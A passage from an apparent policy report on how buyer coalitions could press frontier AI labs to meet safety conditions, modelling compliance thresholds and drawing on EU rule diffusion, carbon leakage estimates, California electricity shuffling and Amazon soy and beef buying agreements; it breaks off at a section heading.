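With *C* at 3% of revenue, the threshold is 6% for an elasticity of 2, 14% for an elasticity of 5 and 26% for an elasticity of 10. It never reaches 100%, because a coalition of all buyers would leave the lab with nobody to sell to. The table's "out of reach" is therefore too pessimistic for a lab that must cut prices to replace customers.

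If customers on a waiting list would buy a fifth of the lab's capacity at the current price, the lab can lose a fifth of its sales without losing revenue. Even if it could replace no other buyers, the coalition would have to provide more than 23% of the lab's revenue, because the waiting list would replace the first 20% and complying would cost the lab 3%.

#### Costs that stop when sales stop

So far, a dollar of lost revenue has counted as a dollar of lost profit. This is roughly right if the lab has already committed to paying for its computing, because leaving chips idle saves it very little. But some costs fall with sales, such as electricity, customer support and any chips the lab rents by the month.

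Suppose these avoidable costs are a fraction *v* of revenue, and the lab refills a fraction *L* of the volume it lost, counting only its own sales. It saves money on the volume it does not refill, so the threshold becomes:

*s*\* = (*C* + *D*) / ((1 − *r* − *v*(1 − *L*))*R*)

If *v* is a quarter and new customers pay the same price as the old ones, so that *r* equals *L*, every threshold rises by a third. In the column with *D* = 0, 3% becomes 4% and 30% becomes 40%. A lab that can easily give up computing capacity is therefore harder to pressure than one with long contracts for it. If the lab refills all its capacity at a discount, it avoids no costs and the original thresholds apply.

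The threshold also rises if the lab can use its idle chips for research.

### When one standard is cheaper than two

A lab that meets a firm-wide condition meets it for every customer. If the condition is separable, the lab can meet it for coalition members alone by selling them a second product line. It will do this unless running two lines costs more than giving everyone the compliant product.

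Bushnell and colleagues describe how a state's size can affect whether its car standards change what manufacturers sell elsewhere. California wanted cars sold in the state to use less fuel than federal law allowed. Because the federal standard applied to the national average, manufacturers could have sold their efficient cars in California and more of their less efficient ones elsewhere. But a large enough state can make it cheaper for manufacturers to build every car to its standard. California's earlier limits on pollution from cars often led to equally strict national rules.

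To see where the tipping point lies for a lab, call the yearly cost of keeping a separate version for the coalition *F*. Extending the condition to outside buyers costs a fraction *e* of what they pay, including any sales lost because they like the compliant version less. Outside buyers pay (1 − *s*)*R* in total, so a single standard is cheaper once *e*(1 − *s*)*R* is less than *F*, which means that the coalition's share must exceed:

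1 − *F*/(*eR*)

If a lab's annual revenue is 100 and *e* is 5%, a lab that spends 4 a year on the second version will switch to a single standard once the coalition provides more than 20% of its revenue. If the second version costs 1 a year, the coalition has to provide more than 80%. If it costs more than 5, the lab will choose a single standard whatever the coalition's size, provided that complying is worthwhile at all.

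#### Early and late changes

Siegmann and Anderljung argue that the cost of a second version depends mainly on how early in development the two versions must diverge, which they call forking. Tesla needed only a late fork in 2019 to meet revised European rules on driver assistance. It used a software update to reduce what Autopilot could do in Europe and left its cars elsewhere unchanged. A rule that chatbots must identify themselves is just as easy to confine to one market, because a company can add a line of text for users there.

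An early fork is much more expensive. If a condition concerns the data a model learns from, a lab may have to collect new data and train a second model. Large general-purpose models are attractive largely because a developer can train one once and then serve more customers at comparatively little cost. A second training run would lose part of that saving. Similarly, medical device companies usually make one version of a product for the whole world because they spend much of their development budget on safety and effectiveness studies, and a different version could require new ones.

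A lab is also less likely to extend a condition to everyone if the cost of meeting it grows with the number of customers. Social media companies employ more content moderators as they gain users, and a 2021 report put Facebook's total at between 15,000 and 35,000. Human review of risky requests would similarly require more staff as customers were added, so a lab would have good reason to provide it only to coalition members. If the coalition instead demanded better protection against attacks on the model itself, the lab could develop it once and give it to everyone.

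Purchasing coalitions are at a disadvantage compared with governments because a lab can more easily sell their members a separate version. The lab already knows who the members are from their contracts, whereas to sell a separate version in Europe it has to work out which users are there, for example from their internet addresses. Labs also already sell different tiers to businesses and consumers, and Siegmann and Anderljung expect a company with separate products to keep them separate when new rules arrive. But they think companies are more likely to choose one standard in industries that replace their products often. That favours the coalition, because labs release new models frequently and would have to update both versions each time.

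#### The Brussels effect

The EU is the best-known case of one market's rules becoming a worldwide standard. Bradford (2012) argued in *The Brussels Effect* that the EU can set standards for companies around the world without other governments' agreement, because companies that want to sell in Europe often find it simplest to follow European rules everywhere.

Bradford's *Exporting Standards* (2014), a shorter version of the argument, lists five conditions for this to happen. The market must be large, its regulators must be able to write and enforce rules, and its voters and politicians must want strict ones. The rules must apply to something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers. Finally, companies must find it impossible or unprofitable to follow different standards in different places.

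A large market matters only to companies that depend on it. European rules on recycling and toxic metals in cars affected Japanese and Korean manufacturers, who sold many cars in Europe, but had little effect on American manufacturers, who sold almost none there. Bradford adds that companies are less dependent on a market if they can divert their sales to other countries. In the compliance threshold, the American carmakers had a low *s*, and a company that can easily divert its sales has a high *r*.

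A purchasing coalition with as much spending power as Europe would have less influence than an EU rule, because its members join by choice and can leave when a rival lab offers them a discount. An EU rule covers every buyer in Europe, including those who would rather have the cheaper product, and regulators can fine companies that break it.

Siegmann and Anderljung applied Bradford's argument to AI in August 2022, when the EU's AI Act was still a proposal. They estimated that Europe made up at least 15% of the world AI market, and concluded that parts of the Act would probably change products sold elsewhere. They thought this especially likely for medical devices but unlikely for credit scoring and many government uses, where suppliers tend to be local. They expected some effect on large general-purpose models, depending partly on whether the final law covered such models and whether developers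 had to change how they trained them.

According to *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026), the final EU AI Act sets separate rules and monitoring for general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, and it applies to companies outside Europe if their systems' outputs affect people in the EU. Nagrath (2026), in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, objects to its reach beyond Europe and warns that the costs could deter American investment in AI. An accompanying code of practice includes a chapter on safety and security, but *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) describes the code as voluntary guidance for showing compliance with the Act.

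Enforcement of the EU AI Act is at an early stage. The EU moved some of the Act's main deadlines in 2026, and the European Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, as Uuk reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). It is harder to tell whether the Act has changed how labs build models for customers outside the EU. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) states that the Act's requirements spread when companies adopt the strictest rules they face, but does not measure how often this happens.

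Europe's data protection law, which took effect in 2018, gives people the right to delete their data and the right to take it elsewhere. A 2019 thesis by Jeremy Colvin, cited by Siegmann and Anderljung, found that 58% of popular websites gave American users both rights. So not every company adopted a single standard, even though the law was backed by large fines and covered a market of several hundred million people. Companies can limit these rights to Europeans fairly late in the process of making a product, so a rule that changed how a lab trains its models might spread further.

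### Published thresholds and what they assume

The closest published estimate of a compliance threshold concerns investors. *The Effect of Green Investment on Corporate Behavior* (Heinkel, Kraus and Zechner, 2001) models a stock market in which green investors refuse to hold shares in polluting firms. The remaining investors must hold more of these shares, which concentrates their risk, so they will buy them only at a lower price. A polluting firm pays to become acceptable to green investors if doing so would raise its share price by more than the cost.

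Heinkel and colleagues found, using realistic numbers, that green investors had to control more than 20% of funds before any polluting firm would reform. Green investors controlled at most 10% at the time.

The figure is sensitive to the assumptions. *The Effect of Tax financed Subsidies on Corporate Behaviour and Green Investment* (Schirnhofer, 2010), a thesis that Zechner supervised, sets out the calculations. In its main example, half of all firms are acceptable to green investors from the start, and reforming costs a firm 5% of its expected cash flow. The first firm reforms when green investors make up 25% of all investors.

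| Change to the main example | Green investors needed before any firm reforms |
|---|---|
| None | 25% |
| Reforming costs a fifth as much | Almost none |
| Reforming costs twice as much | About 60% |
| Three quarters of firms are already acceptable | About 60% |

The last row shows the same problem as the sea-bass case, in a different market. If green investors can already spread their money across three quarters of all firms, they gain little from being able to invest in one more. Other investors also have fewer polluting shares to absorb, so the price of those shares stays high and their owners have little reason to reform the firms.

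The 25% figure does not apply directly to AI. Investors who boycott polluting companies are hard to replace because other investors take on extra risk with every polluting share they buy. A company that buys capacity from a lab takes on no comparable risk, so it may need only a small discount. Even in the stock market, the effect on prices may be weak. *Does Socially Responsible Investing Change Firm Behavior* (2023) cites research by Berk and van Binsbergen suggesting that socially responsible funds change firms' cost of capital too little to affect the firms' investments.

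Studies disagree about how firms respond to such investors. Heath, Macciocchi and colleagues (2023) found that socially responsible funds chose firms that already behaved better and did not significantly change firms' behaviour. This looks like reshuffling among shareholders. But *Influence without Activism* found that companies reduced their greenhouse gas emissions when environmentally minded public pension funds owned more of their shares, even though the funds did not put more pressure on them through shareholder proposals or votes against directors. Managers may have wanted to suit their owners. If labs treat important customers the same way, a coalition could have some influence before it reaches the threshold, although a lab can replace a customer more easily than a company can ignore a shareholder.

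A proposed treaty among middle powers (countries that cannot compete with the superpowers in AI) would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's GDP and at least 20% of its population. To prevent anyone from developing superintelligence, members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software, limit imports of AI services from non-members, and penalise countries that pursued dangerous research.

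According to the proposal, this figure is high enough to put meaningful pressure on the superpowers and low enough to reach without one of them. The coalition is then supposed to grow as the disadvantages of staying outside increase. The 20% is therefore the size at which members would start to act, and the coalition might need to be much larger before any developer changed course. The figure also measures the wrong thing for a purchasing coalition, because a country's GDP is only a rough guide to what its companies spend on AI, and its population is a worse one. Customers can withhold only money, whereas the treaty's members could also withhold chips, which would limit what a lab can build.

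A purchasing coalition could still use *s*\* as the trigger for the conditional pledge described in the previous section. Its members would then avoid the losses from a withdrawal too small to change the developer's conduct.

### One coalition, four outcomes

Suppose a coalition provides 20% of every frontier lab's revenue. Each lab has revenue of 100, and complying would cost it 3. Unless stated otherwise, a lab would recover half of any revenue it lost, so its compliance threshold is 6% of revenue.

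If one lab with a quarter of the industry's capacity already complies and has sold all of it, the coalition's members can all move there by trading places with its other customers. The remaining labs then lose no business and don't change their conduct. If no lab complies yet and the coalition's condition applies to the whole firm, the same coalition is more than three times as large as it needs to be, and the labs change their conduct for everyone.

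If the condition is separable, the labs will still comply, but perhaps only for the members. Extending the condition to outside buyers would cost 5% of the 80 they pay, or 4, so a separate version for members that costs 1 a year is cheaper. If enough customers are waiting to take over all the capacity the coalition would leave, at the price it was paying, *r* is 1 and the labs refuse.

Before acting, a coalition could ask which labs already meet its condition and how much spare capacity they have, and engineers could tell it whether a lab would need to train a second model. The replacement rate is harder to learn in advance because it depends on how other customers would respond to capacity they haven't yet been offered. The lab knows more about those customers than the coalition does, but it has a strong incentive to claim that they are already waiting to buy.

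## What estimates of carbon leakage show about coalition size

Economists have estimated carbon leakage many times, using two methods. Before a policy starts, they simulate it in a model of the world economy. After it has run for some years, they look for its effects in records of trade, output and investment.

Most of the simulations use computable general equilibrium (CGE) models. These models divide the world into regions and industries and start from data on what each produced, bought and sold in a given year. The modeller adds a carbon price in some regions, and the computer adjusts all the other prices until supply equals demand in every market again. The leakage rate, which is analogous to *L*, is the rise in emissions outside the coalition divided by the fall in emissions inside it.

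A statistical study compares real firms, industries or countries that faced a higher carbon price with similar ones that did not. This method requires fewer assumptions about how markets work, but a recession or a change in fuel prices can hide leakage or look like it. Researchers can also detect only the kinds of leakage they have data on.

### Size in the models

*Would Border Carbon Adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?* (Branger and Quirion, 2013) combined 310 estimates from 25 modelling studies published between 2004 and 2012. Leakage was typically between 5% and 25%, with a mean of 14%, when the coalition did not charge importers for the carbon in their goods. The mean was 6% when it did.

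They then used a regression to separate the effect of coalition size from other differences between the studies. Expanding the coalition from Europe (15% of world emissions) to a group that also includes China and most industrialised countries (71%) lowers leakage by about 7 percentage points. The table gives the regression's predictions for a 20% cut in emissions, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

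| Coalition | No border charge | Strongest border charge |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | 17% (7 to 27%) | 0% (−21 to 21%) |
| Industrialised countries except Russia | 12% (1 to 24%) | −4% (−27 to 19%) |
| The same countries and China | 10% (−3 to 22%) | −7% (−31 to 17%) |

The effect of coalition size is statistically clear, but the prediction for any one coalition is very uncertain, and about half of the variation between estimates remains unexplained. Estimated leakage falls with size by a proportion close to that given by the simple leakage formula. With both elasticities at 1, the formula's *L* drops from 46% to 22% as a coalition grows from 15% to 71% of the market.

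Chen and colleagues analysed 25 modelling studies of emissions trading, in which a government caps emissions and companies trade permits. The mean leakage rate was 27%, and the estimates ranged from −8% to 90%. For every additional 10 percentage points of world emissions that a scheme covered, leakage was 4.7 percentage points lower, nearly four times the effect that Branger and Quirion found.

The two reviews draw on different kinds of model. CGE models supplied 87% of Branger and Quirion's estimates, whereas Chen and colleagues included more single-sector models, often of energy. CGE models give higher leakage than other models in the first review but lower leakage in the second. Both reviews support the claim that larger coalitions leak less, but neither gives a reliable figure for how much less.

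Leakage also depends on who joins the coalition. Chen and colleagues cite a simulation by Paroussos and colleagues in which leakage through lost competitiveness falls from 28% to 3% when China joins the EU's efforts. China has a large market and energy-intensive industry, so outside the coalition it would have taken over much of the production that Europe gave up. A purchasing coalition should likewise gain more from recruiting the company most likely to buy the capacity its members give up than from recruiting an equally large company that has no use for it.

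The models disagree on whether a coalition loses a larger share of its cut to leakage as it cuts deeper. Branger and Quirion mention one model in which leakage rises from 15% to 21% as Europe's cut grows from 10% to 30% of its emissions, and another in which it falls from 32% to 27%.

### What the records show

Leakage is often hard to find in real trade data. Chen and colleagues pooled 13 estimates from three statistical studies and found no significant effect of emissions trading on international trade in goods. But most of this research covers the early years of the EU scheme, when vulnerable industries received many free permits. Those industries were unlikely to lose business to foreign rivals because of the scheme, so the result doesn't show what would have happened if they had paid full price for their permits.

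The shift was clearer in investment. Across 25 estimates from four studies, companies covered by emissions trading moved investment to places without it. In China's pilot schemes, the shift appeared within about three years, although the average carbon price was only about $5 a tonne. Many models miss this effect because they assume capital cannot move between regions. By contrast, companies in Tokyo and neighbouring Saitama reduced emissions even at sites their local schemes did not cover.

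Other researchers do find leakage through trade. Böning, di Nino and Folger conclude in *The EU must stop carbon leakage at the border* that the EU scheme reduced Europe's emissions but increased its imports of carbon-intensive goods. The OECD working paper *Carbon prices, emissions and international trade* gives a rough calculation of trade leakage for cement and steel plants, at around 13% of the domestic emissions reduction.

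*How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade* (Hemmerlé, Kruse and Pisu, 2025) estimated leakage for 14 manufacturing sectors in 49 countries between 2000 and 2020. The median was around 3% and the mean 14%, because a minority of sectors and countries leaked heavily. Small open economies and producers of basic metals had some of the highest rates. The mean is therefore a poor guide to most of the industries in the study, and an average across AI customers as different as a hospital and a software company may be too.

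Misch and Wingender (2021), in *Revisiting Carbon Leakage*, suspected that earlier studies had found little leakage because carbon prices had been low and had barely changed. They instead used energy prices, which vary far more and which taxes push up in much the same way. Their data covered 21 sectors in 38 countries from 2005 to 2015. When an industry's energy price rose by 10%, its emissions fell by about 5% and the carbon in its exports by about 3%. The carbon in imports hardly changed, so most of the leakage came from lost sales abroad.

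The leakage rate averaged 25% but was only 7% for the United States. Rates for 15 western European countries, each acting alone, ranged from 18% for Greece to 44% for Luxembourg. The rate fell to 15% when those countries acted as a single bloc.

Misch and Wingender estimated the bloc's leakage by applying the same price responses to its combined trade with the rest of the world. If France acts alone and loses steel orders to Germany, the extra German emissions count as leakage. If both countries act, German steelmakers gain no cost advantage over French ones, and only sales to the rest of the world are at risk. This is a good reason to expect larger coalitions to leak less, but it is a calculation from trade data, and Misch and Wingender did not observe the bloc acting together.

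For AI, a larger gap in this evidence is that statistical studies of trade mostly leave out the energy channel, which is leakage through fuel prices. This channel is the closest to leakage from a purchasing coalition, and researchers know about it mainly from models. Misch and Wingender warn that leaving it out makes their own estimates too low. Branger and Quirion cite research finding that it accounts for the larger part of leakage.

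### Leakage across an open border

Leakage can reach 100% when a country shares a market with its neighbours. *Overlapping Climate Policies* (Perino, Ritz and van Benthem, 2021) describes a Dutch carbon price on power stations that comes on top of the EU's. Dutch power stations generate less, but the Netherlands still needs electricity and can import it from other countries. If imports replace all the lost output and come from equally dirty plants, emissions rise abroad by as much as they fall at home.

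In their model, the share of lost output that foreign plants replace is:

*m* / (*m* + *d*/*f*)

Here *m* is the foreign plants' share of the market, *d* is the size of the demand elasticity and *f* is the foreign plants' supply elasticity. If foreign plants have 20% of the market, *d* is 0.5 and *f* is 5, they replace 67% of the lost output. If they also emit twice as much carbon per unit of electricity, leakage is 133%, so the policy increases total emissions. If the foreign plants have little spare capacity and *f* is 1, they replace less than 30% of the lost output.

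Elastic supply raises leakage here because the Dutch policy removes supply, so leakage depends on how easily other suppliers can expand. It lowered leakage in the formula for a purchasing coalition, where the coalition removes demand by not buying AI and leakage depends on how easily other buyers can expand.

Analysts estimated that a planned Dutch price floor for electricity would cut emissions in the Netherlands by 26 million tonnes in 2030 but emissions across the EU by only 4 million, a leakage rate of 85%. With Belgium, Luxembourg, France and Germany also in the scheme, the estimate fell to 61%, meaning that higher emissions in other countries on the same grid would still offset more than half of the coalition's reduction.

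The EU's cap on total emissions can cancel part of the cut that survives leakage. When Dutch power stations need fewer permits, companies elsewhere can buy them and emit more, which Perino and colleagues call the waterbed effect. With a fixed cap, as the EU had before 2018, the offset is complete. Under the reformed rules, they estimate an offset of 21% for 2020. Of every 100 tonnes that the Netherlands cut that year, 15 would have survived leakage and 12 would have survived both effects. Under the regional scheme, 31 would have survived both. *Carbon leakage in a small open economy* (2020) similarly finds that a national carbon tax on Denmark's whole economy would leak about 70%, and attributes this to EU climate policies.

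When the Netherlands taxed air passengers, some customers crossed the border themselves. From July 2008, the tax added €11.25 to a short-haul ticket and €45 to a long-haul one. Amsterdam's Schiphol airport lost nearly two million passengers because of the tax, according to research that Perino and colleagues cite, but about a million more Dutch travellers flew from foreign airports. The government abolished the tax after a year.

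A purchasing coalition can also have an open border. Suppose a bank cancels its contract with Lab B but buys customer-service software from a company that runs it on Lab B's models. Some of the bank's employees may also open personal accounts with Lab B. If all of the bank's former use returns in these ways, leakage is 100% even if Lab B offers no one a discount.

### Border charges and flow-down

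A border carbon adjustment charges importers for the carbon that foreign producers emitted in making their goods. Buyers then pay about as much in carbon charges on imported steel as on domestic steel. Some versions also refund the carbon price to exporters so they can compete abroad. According to the news site RegFollower, the EU has introduced such a charge for importers of certain energy-intensive goods while it phases out free permits by 2034.

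In the models, such charges reduce leakage but do not eliminate it. Branger and Quirion estimate a reduction of 6 percentage points, other things being equal, and Chen and colleagues estimate about 8. The reduction depends heavily on how the charge is designed. In Branger and Quirion's regression, covering imports from every sector, instead of only heavy industry, lowers leakage by a further 11 points. Refunding exporters lowers it by 4 points, and basing the charge on foreign producers' actual emissions instead of a domestic benchmark lowers it by about 3.

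A border charge needs reliable figures for the carbon in each shipment and a rule against reshuffling. Without that rule, a foreign power company could send the coalition only its clean electricity. Perino and colleagues compare two estimates for California. In one study, 65 to 75% of the reduction leaked when the state exempted power stations outside its borders. In the other, only 9% leaked when the state charged for imported electricity and banned reshuffling. The studies used different models, so the rules may not account for the whole difference.

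Even a perfect border charge does not reduce leakage through the energy channel. If Europe burns less oil and the price falls, an Indian driver may buy more petrol, but the driver exports nothing to Europe that the charge could apply to.

The nearest equivalent for a purchasing coalition is flow-down, a requirement that a buyer's own suppliers meet the same condition. A bank, for example, would bar its software suppliers by contract from using models from a lab that refuses outside testing. The US Department of Defense tried something similar with its contractors in its 2026 dispute with Anthropic, though for a different purpose.

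To see how much the wording matters, suppose the coalition's members buy 20 units of computing directly from Lab B, and their suppliers buy another 30, using 10 of those for members' work. Lab B then has 30 units at stake under a narrow clause that covers only the suppliers' work for members, and 50 under a broad clause that covers everything the suppliers do.

The narrow clause is easier to accept but allows reshuffling. A software company that already uses both labs can run the bank's work on Lab A's models and move an equal amount of another customer's work to Lab B, so Lab B loses no business. Under the broad clause, the software company has to stop buying from Lab B altogether and in effect joins the coalition. Unlike a border charge, the broad clause also weakens the AI counterpart of the energy channel, because the software company can no longer buy discounted capacity from Lab B.

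Members could enforce either clause only if they knew which models their suppliers used. A software company can switch models without its customers noticing, so a bank would need a right to inspect its supplier's usage records, and perhaps those of the supplier's own suppliers. A supplier would also sign a clause only if it valued the members' business more than its access to Lab B. A small company that earns most of its revenue from banks would probably sign a broad clause. A large cloud provider that earns 1% of its revenue from them probably would not, and most of the leakage may run through that provider.

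### Which findings apply to AI

For carbon, reviews of the models and Misch and Wingender's calculations show that leakage falls as a coalition grows. The same is probably true for AI, because each new member leaves one fewer outside buyer. But the effect could be small if the new member was never likely to buy the capacity the others gave up.

The percentages from carbon leakage estimates do not apply to AI purchasing coalitions. They partly reflect the cost of moving heavy goods such as cement, which protects some producers from distant rivals, whereas a lab can serve a customer on another continent over the internet at little extra cost. The estimates also depend on how much coal, oil and gas producers cut their output when prices fall, and a lab with chips already installed has little reason to cut its output. A steelmaker that wants to avoid a carbon price may also have to build a plant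 abroad, which takes years, while a lab can use the same chips to serve a new customer as soon as it finds one.

All three differences suggest that volume leakage in AI could happen faster than carbon leakage and exceed its 14% average, at least until labs can adjust their orders for new chips. Customers' reluctance to switch models slows and reduces leakage, but the carbon research doesn't indicate how strong that reluctance is.

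A lab's decision depends on the revenue replacement rate, *r*, which even an accurate value of *L* would not give. If recruiting more members lowers *r* by a few points, the reduction helps most when the lab could otherwise replace nearly all the lost revenue, because the compliance threshold changes fastest with *r* in that range.

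## Buyer coalitions in other markets: what happened to the demand they withdrew

Most estimates of carbon leakage concern policies that raise producers' costs, whereas a purchasing coalition refuses to buy. Large buyers have done something similar with electricity, soybeans, beef, palm oil and Russian crude oil. In each market, other customers were willing to buy what they refused.

### Electricity in California

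California imports about 30% of its electricity, much of it from coal. *Electric Power Resource "Shuffling" and Subnational Carbon Regulation* (Rossi and Smith, 2014) reports that these imports account for more than half of the carbon dioxide from the state's electricity use. California therefore extended its carbon market to imports. Companies that import electricity need permits for the emissions from generating it, so unlike buyers in neighbouring states, they have a reason to avoid coal power.

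In 2008, before the market opened, Bushnell and colleagues calculated whether companies could meet California's target without anyone changing how they generated power. The target was 80 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, the amount that the state's electricity use had caused in 1990. The researchers projected that California would use 340 terawatt-hours in 2020. In 2004, dams, nuclear plants and other zero-carbon sources in the western power market produced 265 terawatt-hours. If Californian companies bought all of that, they would need only 75 terawatt-hours more, and generating that would emit about 30 million tonnes. California would beat its target by 50 million tonnes on paper, while coal plants sold their power to other states and ran as before.

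As in the sea-bass case, there was more compliant supply than the coalition needed. At the emission rate in this calculation, about 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour, the companies could get 200 terawatt-hours from fossil fuels and still meet the target. The other 140 terawatt-hours would take just over half of the zero-carbon power that already existed.

Bushnell and colleagues presented these numbers as an illustration, because the calculation assumes that western electricity companies could and would trade all this power. The federal government, for example, owns some of the dams and favours particular customers. But even after leaving out the largest source of federal hydropower, the researchers concluded that California was too small a buyer for a carbon market to change much without further rules.

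Recruiting nearby states would have helped less than their size suggests. Bushnell and colleagues also considered a scheme in which Arizona, New Mexico, Oregon and Washington joined California. If the five states built the renewable plants that other laws already required, they could return to 1990 emissions with only a small amount of new zero-carbon generation anywhere in the region. Oregon and Washington already relied heavily on hydropower and nuclear plants, so they would have added clean supply to the coalition as well as demand. Similarly, if an AI purchasing coalition recruits companies that already buy from a compliant lab, its market share grows but the other labs lose no extra sales.

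#### How companies can shuffle power

In Rossi and Smith's example, a Californian company that buys from a coal plant swaps contracts with a Nevada company that buys from a gas plant. Both plants run as before, but the Californian company needs fewer permits. If the coal plant is further from Nevada than the gas plant is, it may even have to burn more coal to make up for electricity lost along the power lines.

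Companies can get a similar result by not naming the plant that supplies their power. California assigns grid electricity from unknown sources a default emissions rate of 0.428 tonnes per megawatt-hour, about what a fairly clean gas plant emits. A coal plant emits roughly twice as much. A company that ends its contract with a coal plant and buys unnamed power instead can therefore report about half the emissions for that power, even if the same coal plant is still supplying the grid. Rossi and Smith cite an estimate that relabelling all named power in this way would lower reported emissions by 10 million tons without reducing actual emissions.

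California anticipated this and banned shuffling from the start. But the ban conflicted with federal regulation of the electricity market, and the state suspended enforcement. It later listed "safe harbours", transactions it would not treat as shuffling. Rossi and Smith thought this would leave companies no clearer about what the rules allowed. The low estimate of California's leakage in the previous section, 9%, assumed an effective ban.

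A purchasing coalition will need its own default for software suppliers that do not name the AI model they use. If members may assume that an unnamed model complies, a supplier using a non-compliant one has a good reason not to name it. Requiring members to assume non-compliance would mean that a supplier has to name a compliant model to keep the members' business.

### Amazon soybeans

In 2006, Greenpeace linked the American commodity traders Cargill, Bunge and ADM to the destruction of the Amazon rainforest. That July, two trade associations announced that their members would stop buying soybeans grown on newly cleared land in the Amazon. These members handled about 90% of the soy trade there. The agreement, called the Soy Moratorium, at first covered land cleared after July 2006. The parties later moved the date to July 2008.

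A group of traders, environmental organisations and government agencies checked compliance. Each year it mapped soy fields, compared them with government satellite data on deforestation, and listed the farms that had broken the rule. Traders had to consult the list before buying soy.

Soy farmers largely stopped clearing forest. According to Mongabay's *Brazil's soy moratorium dramatically reduced Amazon deforestation* (2015), 30% of soy expansion in the Amazon had replaced forest before the agreement, compared with about 1% afterwards. But deforestation was already falling in 2006, and the government was penalising illegal clearing more heavily, so this comparison does not show how much of the drop the traders caused.

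In *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium reduced deforestation* (2020), Heilmayr, Rausch and colleagues separated the two effects by comparing land where the agreement mattered with land where it had little or no effect. The agreement covered the Amazon but not the Cerrado, the savanna next to it, and it mattered mainly on land suited to soy. They followed about 279,000 forested points in both regions from 2002 to 2016. On land suited to soy, annual deforestation fell by 0.70 percentage points more in the Amazon than in the Cerrado. On other land there was almost no difference, as one would expect if the soy agreement had caused the gap rather than a general crackdown in the Amazon.

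Their combined estimate is that the moratorium reduced deforestation on soy-suitable land by 0.66 percentage points a year (95% confidence interval 0.34 to 0.98). That is 35% less than they would have expected without it, or about 18,000 square kilometres of forest saved over ten years. The moratorium accounts for roughly a quarter of the total decline in deforestation on this land.

#### Where the demand went

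Heilmayr and colleagues also looked for leakage. Soy-suitable land in the Cerrado near the boundary did not lose forest faster than similar land further away, which suggests that soy farmers had not moved just across the boundary. Deforestation also did not rise, relative to the Cerrado, in parts of the Amazon that nobody monitored for soy. Soy farmers did not clear significantly more forest for other uses, such as pasture.

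These tests cannot detect leakage to more distant places. *The rise and fall of the Amazon Soy Moratorium* (Rausch, Reis and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges evidence that some of the pressure on forests moved to other regions, including the Cerrado.

Most of the traders' demand went to land that farmers had cleared before the cutoff date. Rausch and colleagues put the supply of such land at 9.7 to 15 million hectares, enough to more than triple the Amazon's soy area with little new clearing. They also found no systematic difference in the prices farmers received inside and outside the area the moratorium covered. Farmers could therefore comply at little cost, so *C* in the compliance threshold was low.

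The traders' 90% share was probably also important, although uncommitted buyers could have taken a fair amount of soy from newly cleared land. If the soy area had grown by 10% a year and 30% of that growth had replaced forest, as before 2006, the excluded soy would have made up less than 3% of the crop after one year. Traders outside the agreement bought about 10% of the crop, so they could have bought all the excluded soy and left their usual soy to the committed traders. The excluded soy would not have exceeded what they bought until the fifth year. Yet the monitors found violations on only 1.4% of the area planted with soy. One explanation is that a farmer who clears land expects to use it for decades and does not want to depend on a tenth of the market for that long.

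A farmer also could not get around the rule by selling soy from old fields to committed traders and soy from new fields to everyone else, because a farmer who planted soy on newly cleared land could lose the committed traders' business for the entire crop. Rausch and colleagues consider this whole-farm rule essential to the agreement's success. A coalition of AI buyers could adopt a similar rule by refusing to buy any of a lab's models if the lab had released one without the required tests.

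In two of the main soy states, Heilmayr and colleagues also found that the effect was largest where the traders' group monitored the land and farmers had entered it in a public property register. They found no significant effect where neither was the case. The government had paid for both the register and the satellite data, so the traders did not have to build their own system from scratch.

### Amazon beef

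Beef buyers tried something similar three years later. Under pressure from Greenpeace and retailers, four of Brazil's largest meatpackers promised in 2009 not to buy cattle from ranches that cleared any more forest. Prosecutors also persuaded many slaughterhouse companies to sign legally binding agreements not to buy from ranches with illegal clearing. Gibbs, Munger and colleagues (2015) report in *Did Ranchers and Slaughterhouses Respond to Zero-Deforestation Agreements in the Brazilian Amazon?* that these agreements came to include two thirds of the federally inspected slaughterhouses in the Brazilian Amazon. But only three large companies had committed to a monitoring system, and the ranches they monitored sold about half of the cattle slaughtered there.

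Gibbs and colleagues studied four slaughterhouses in the state of Pará that belonged to one of these companies, JBS. They matched 79% of almost 55,000 cattle purchases from 2008 to 2013 to mapped ranches, then compared those ranches with deforestation data. The other purchases came from ranches that were unregistered or that they could not reliably identify. In 2009, 36% of the ranches that supplied JBS had recently cleared forest, but by 2013 only 4% had. Before the agreements, recent clearing made no difference to whether JBS bought from a ranch. By 2013, it roughly halved the chance of a purchase.

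JBS achieved some of this by changing suppliers. Of the 755 ranches in one comparison that sold to JBS in 2013, only 178 had also sold to it in 2009. The new suppliers had less forest left than the ranches that had stopped selling to JBS (15% of their land compared with 21%). About a third had almost none, and a ranch with no forest meets the condition without changing anything.

But there are signs that some ranchers changed too. Among ranches that still had forest, the new suppliers cleared 19% of it in the three years before the agreements and 2% from 2010 to 2012, while those that stopped selling to JBS went from 16% to 4.5%. Ranchers also hurried to enter their land in the public register, which JBS now required. Registered ranches accounted for 2% of its purchases in October 2009 and 96% by the end of 2013. Gibbs and colleagues still thought further research was needed to establish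 how much of the fall in deforestation the agreements had caused.

#### How cattle got around the agreements

A rancher who had cleared forest could sell to a slaughterhouse with no monitoring system, or raise cattle on the newly cleared land and move them to a compliant ranch shortly before sale. The companies checked only the last ranch, so the moved cattle counted as compliant. Ranchers told Gibbs and colleagues that moving cattle this way was common and that they saw nothing wrong with it. A typical comment was "The cows are not embargoed, only the land."

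Alix-Garcia and Gibbs (2017), in *Forest conservation effects of Brazil's zero deforestation cattle agreements undermined by leakage*, estimated the agreements' effect from differences in when slaughterhouses in Pará and Mato Grosso came under them. They found that, by the end of 2014, the agreements had no average effect on forest cover in the areas around the slaughterhouses that had joined. Moffette and Gibbs concluded that the agreements pushed cattle into areas where soy had previously expanded, and that this increased deforestation.

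JBS's records alone would have suggested a clear success. A coalition of AI buyers could be misled in the same way if it counted how many members used compliant models but did not check what the other labs were doing.

### How the Soy Moratorium ended

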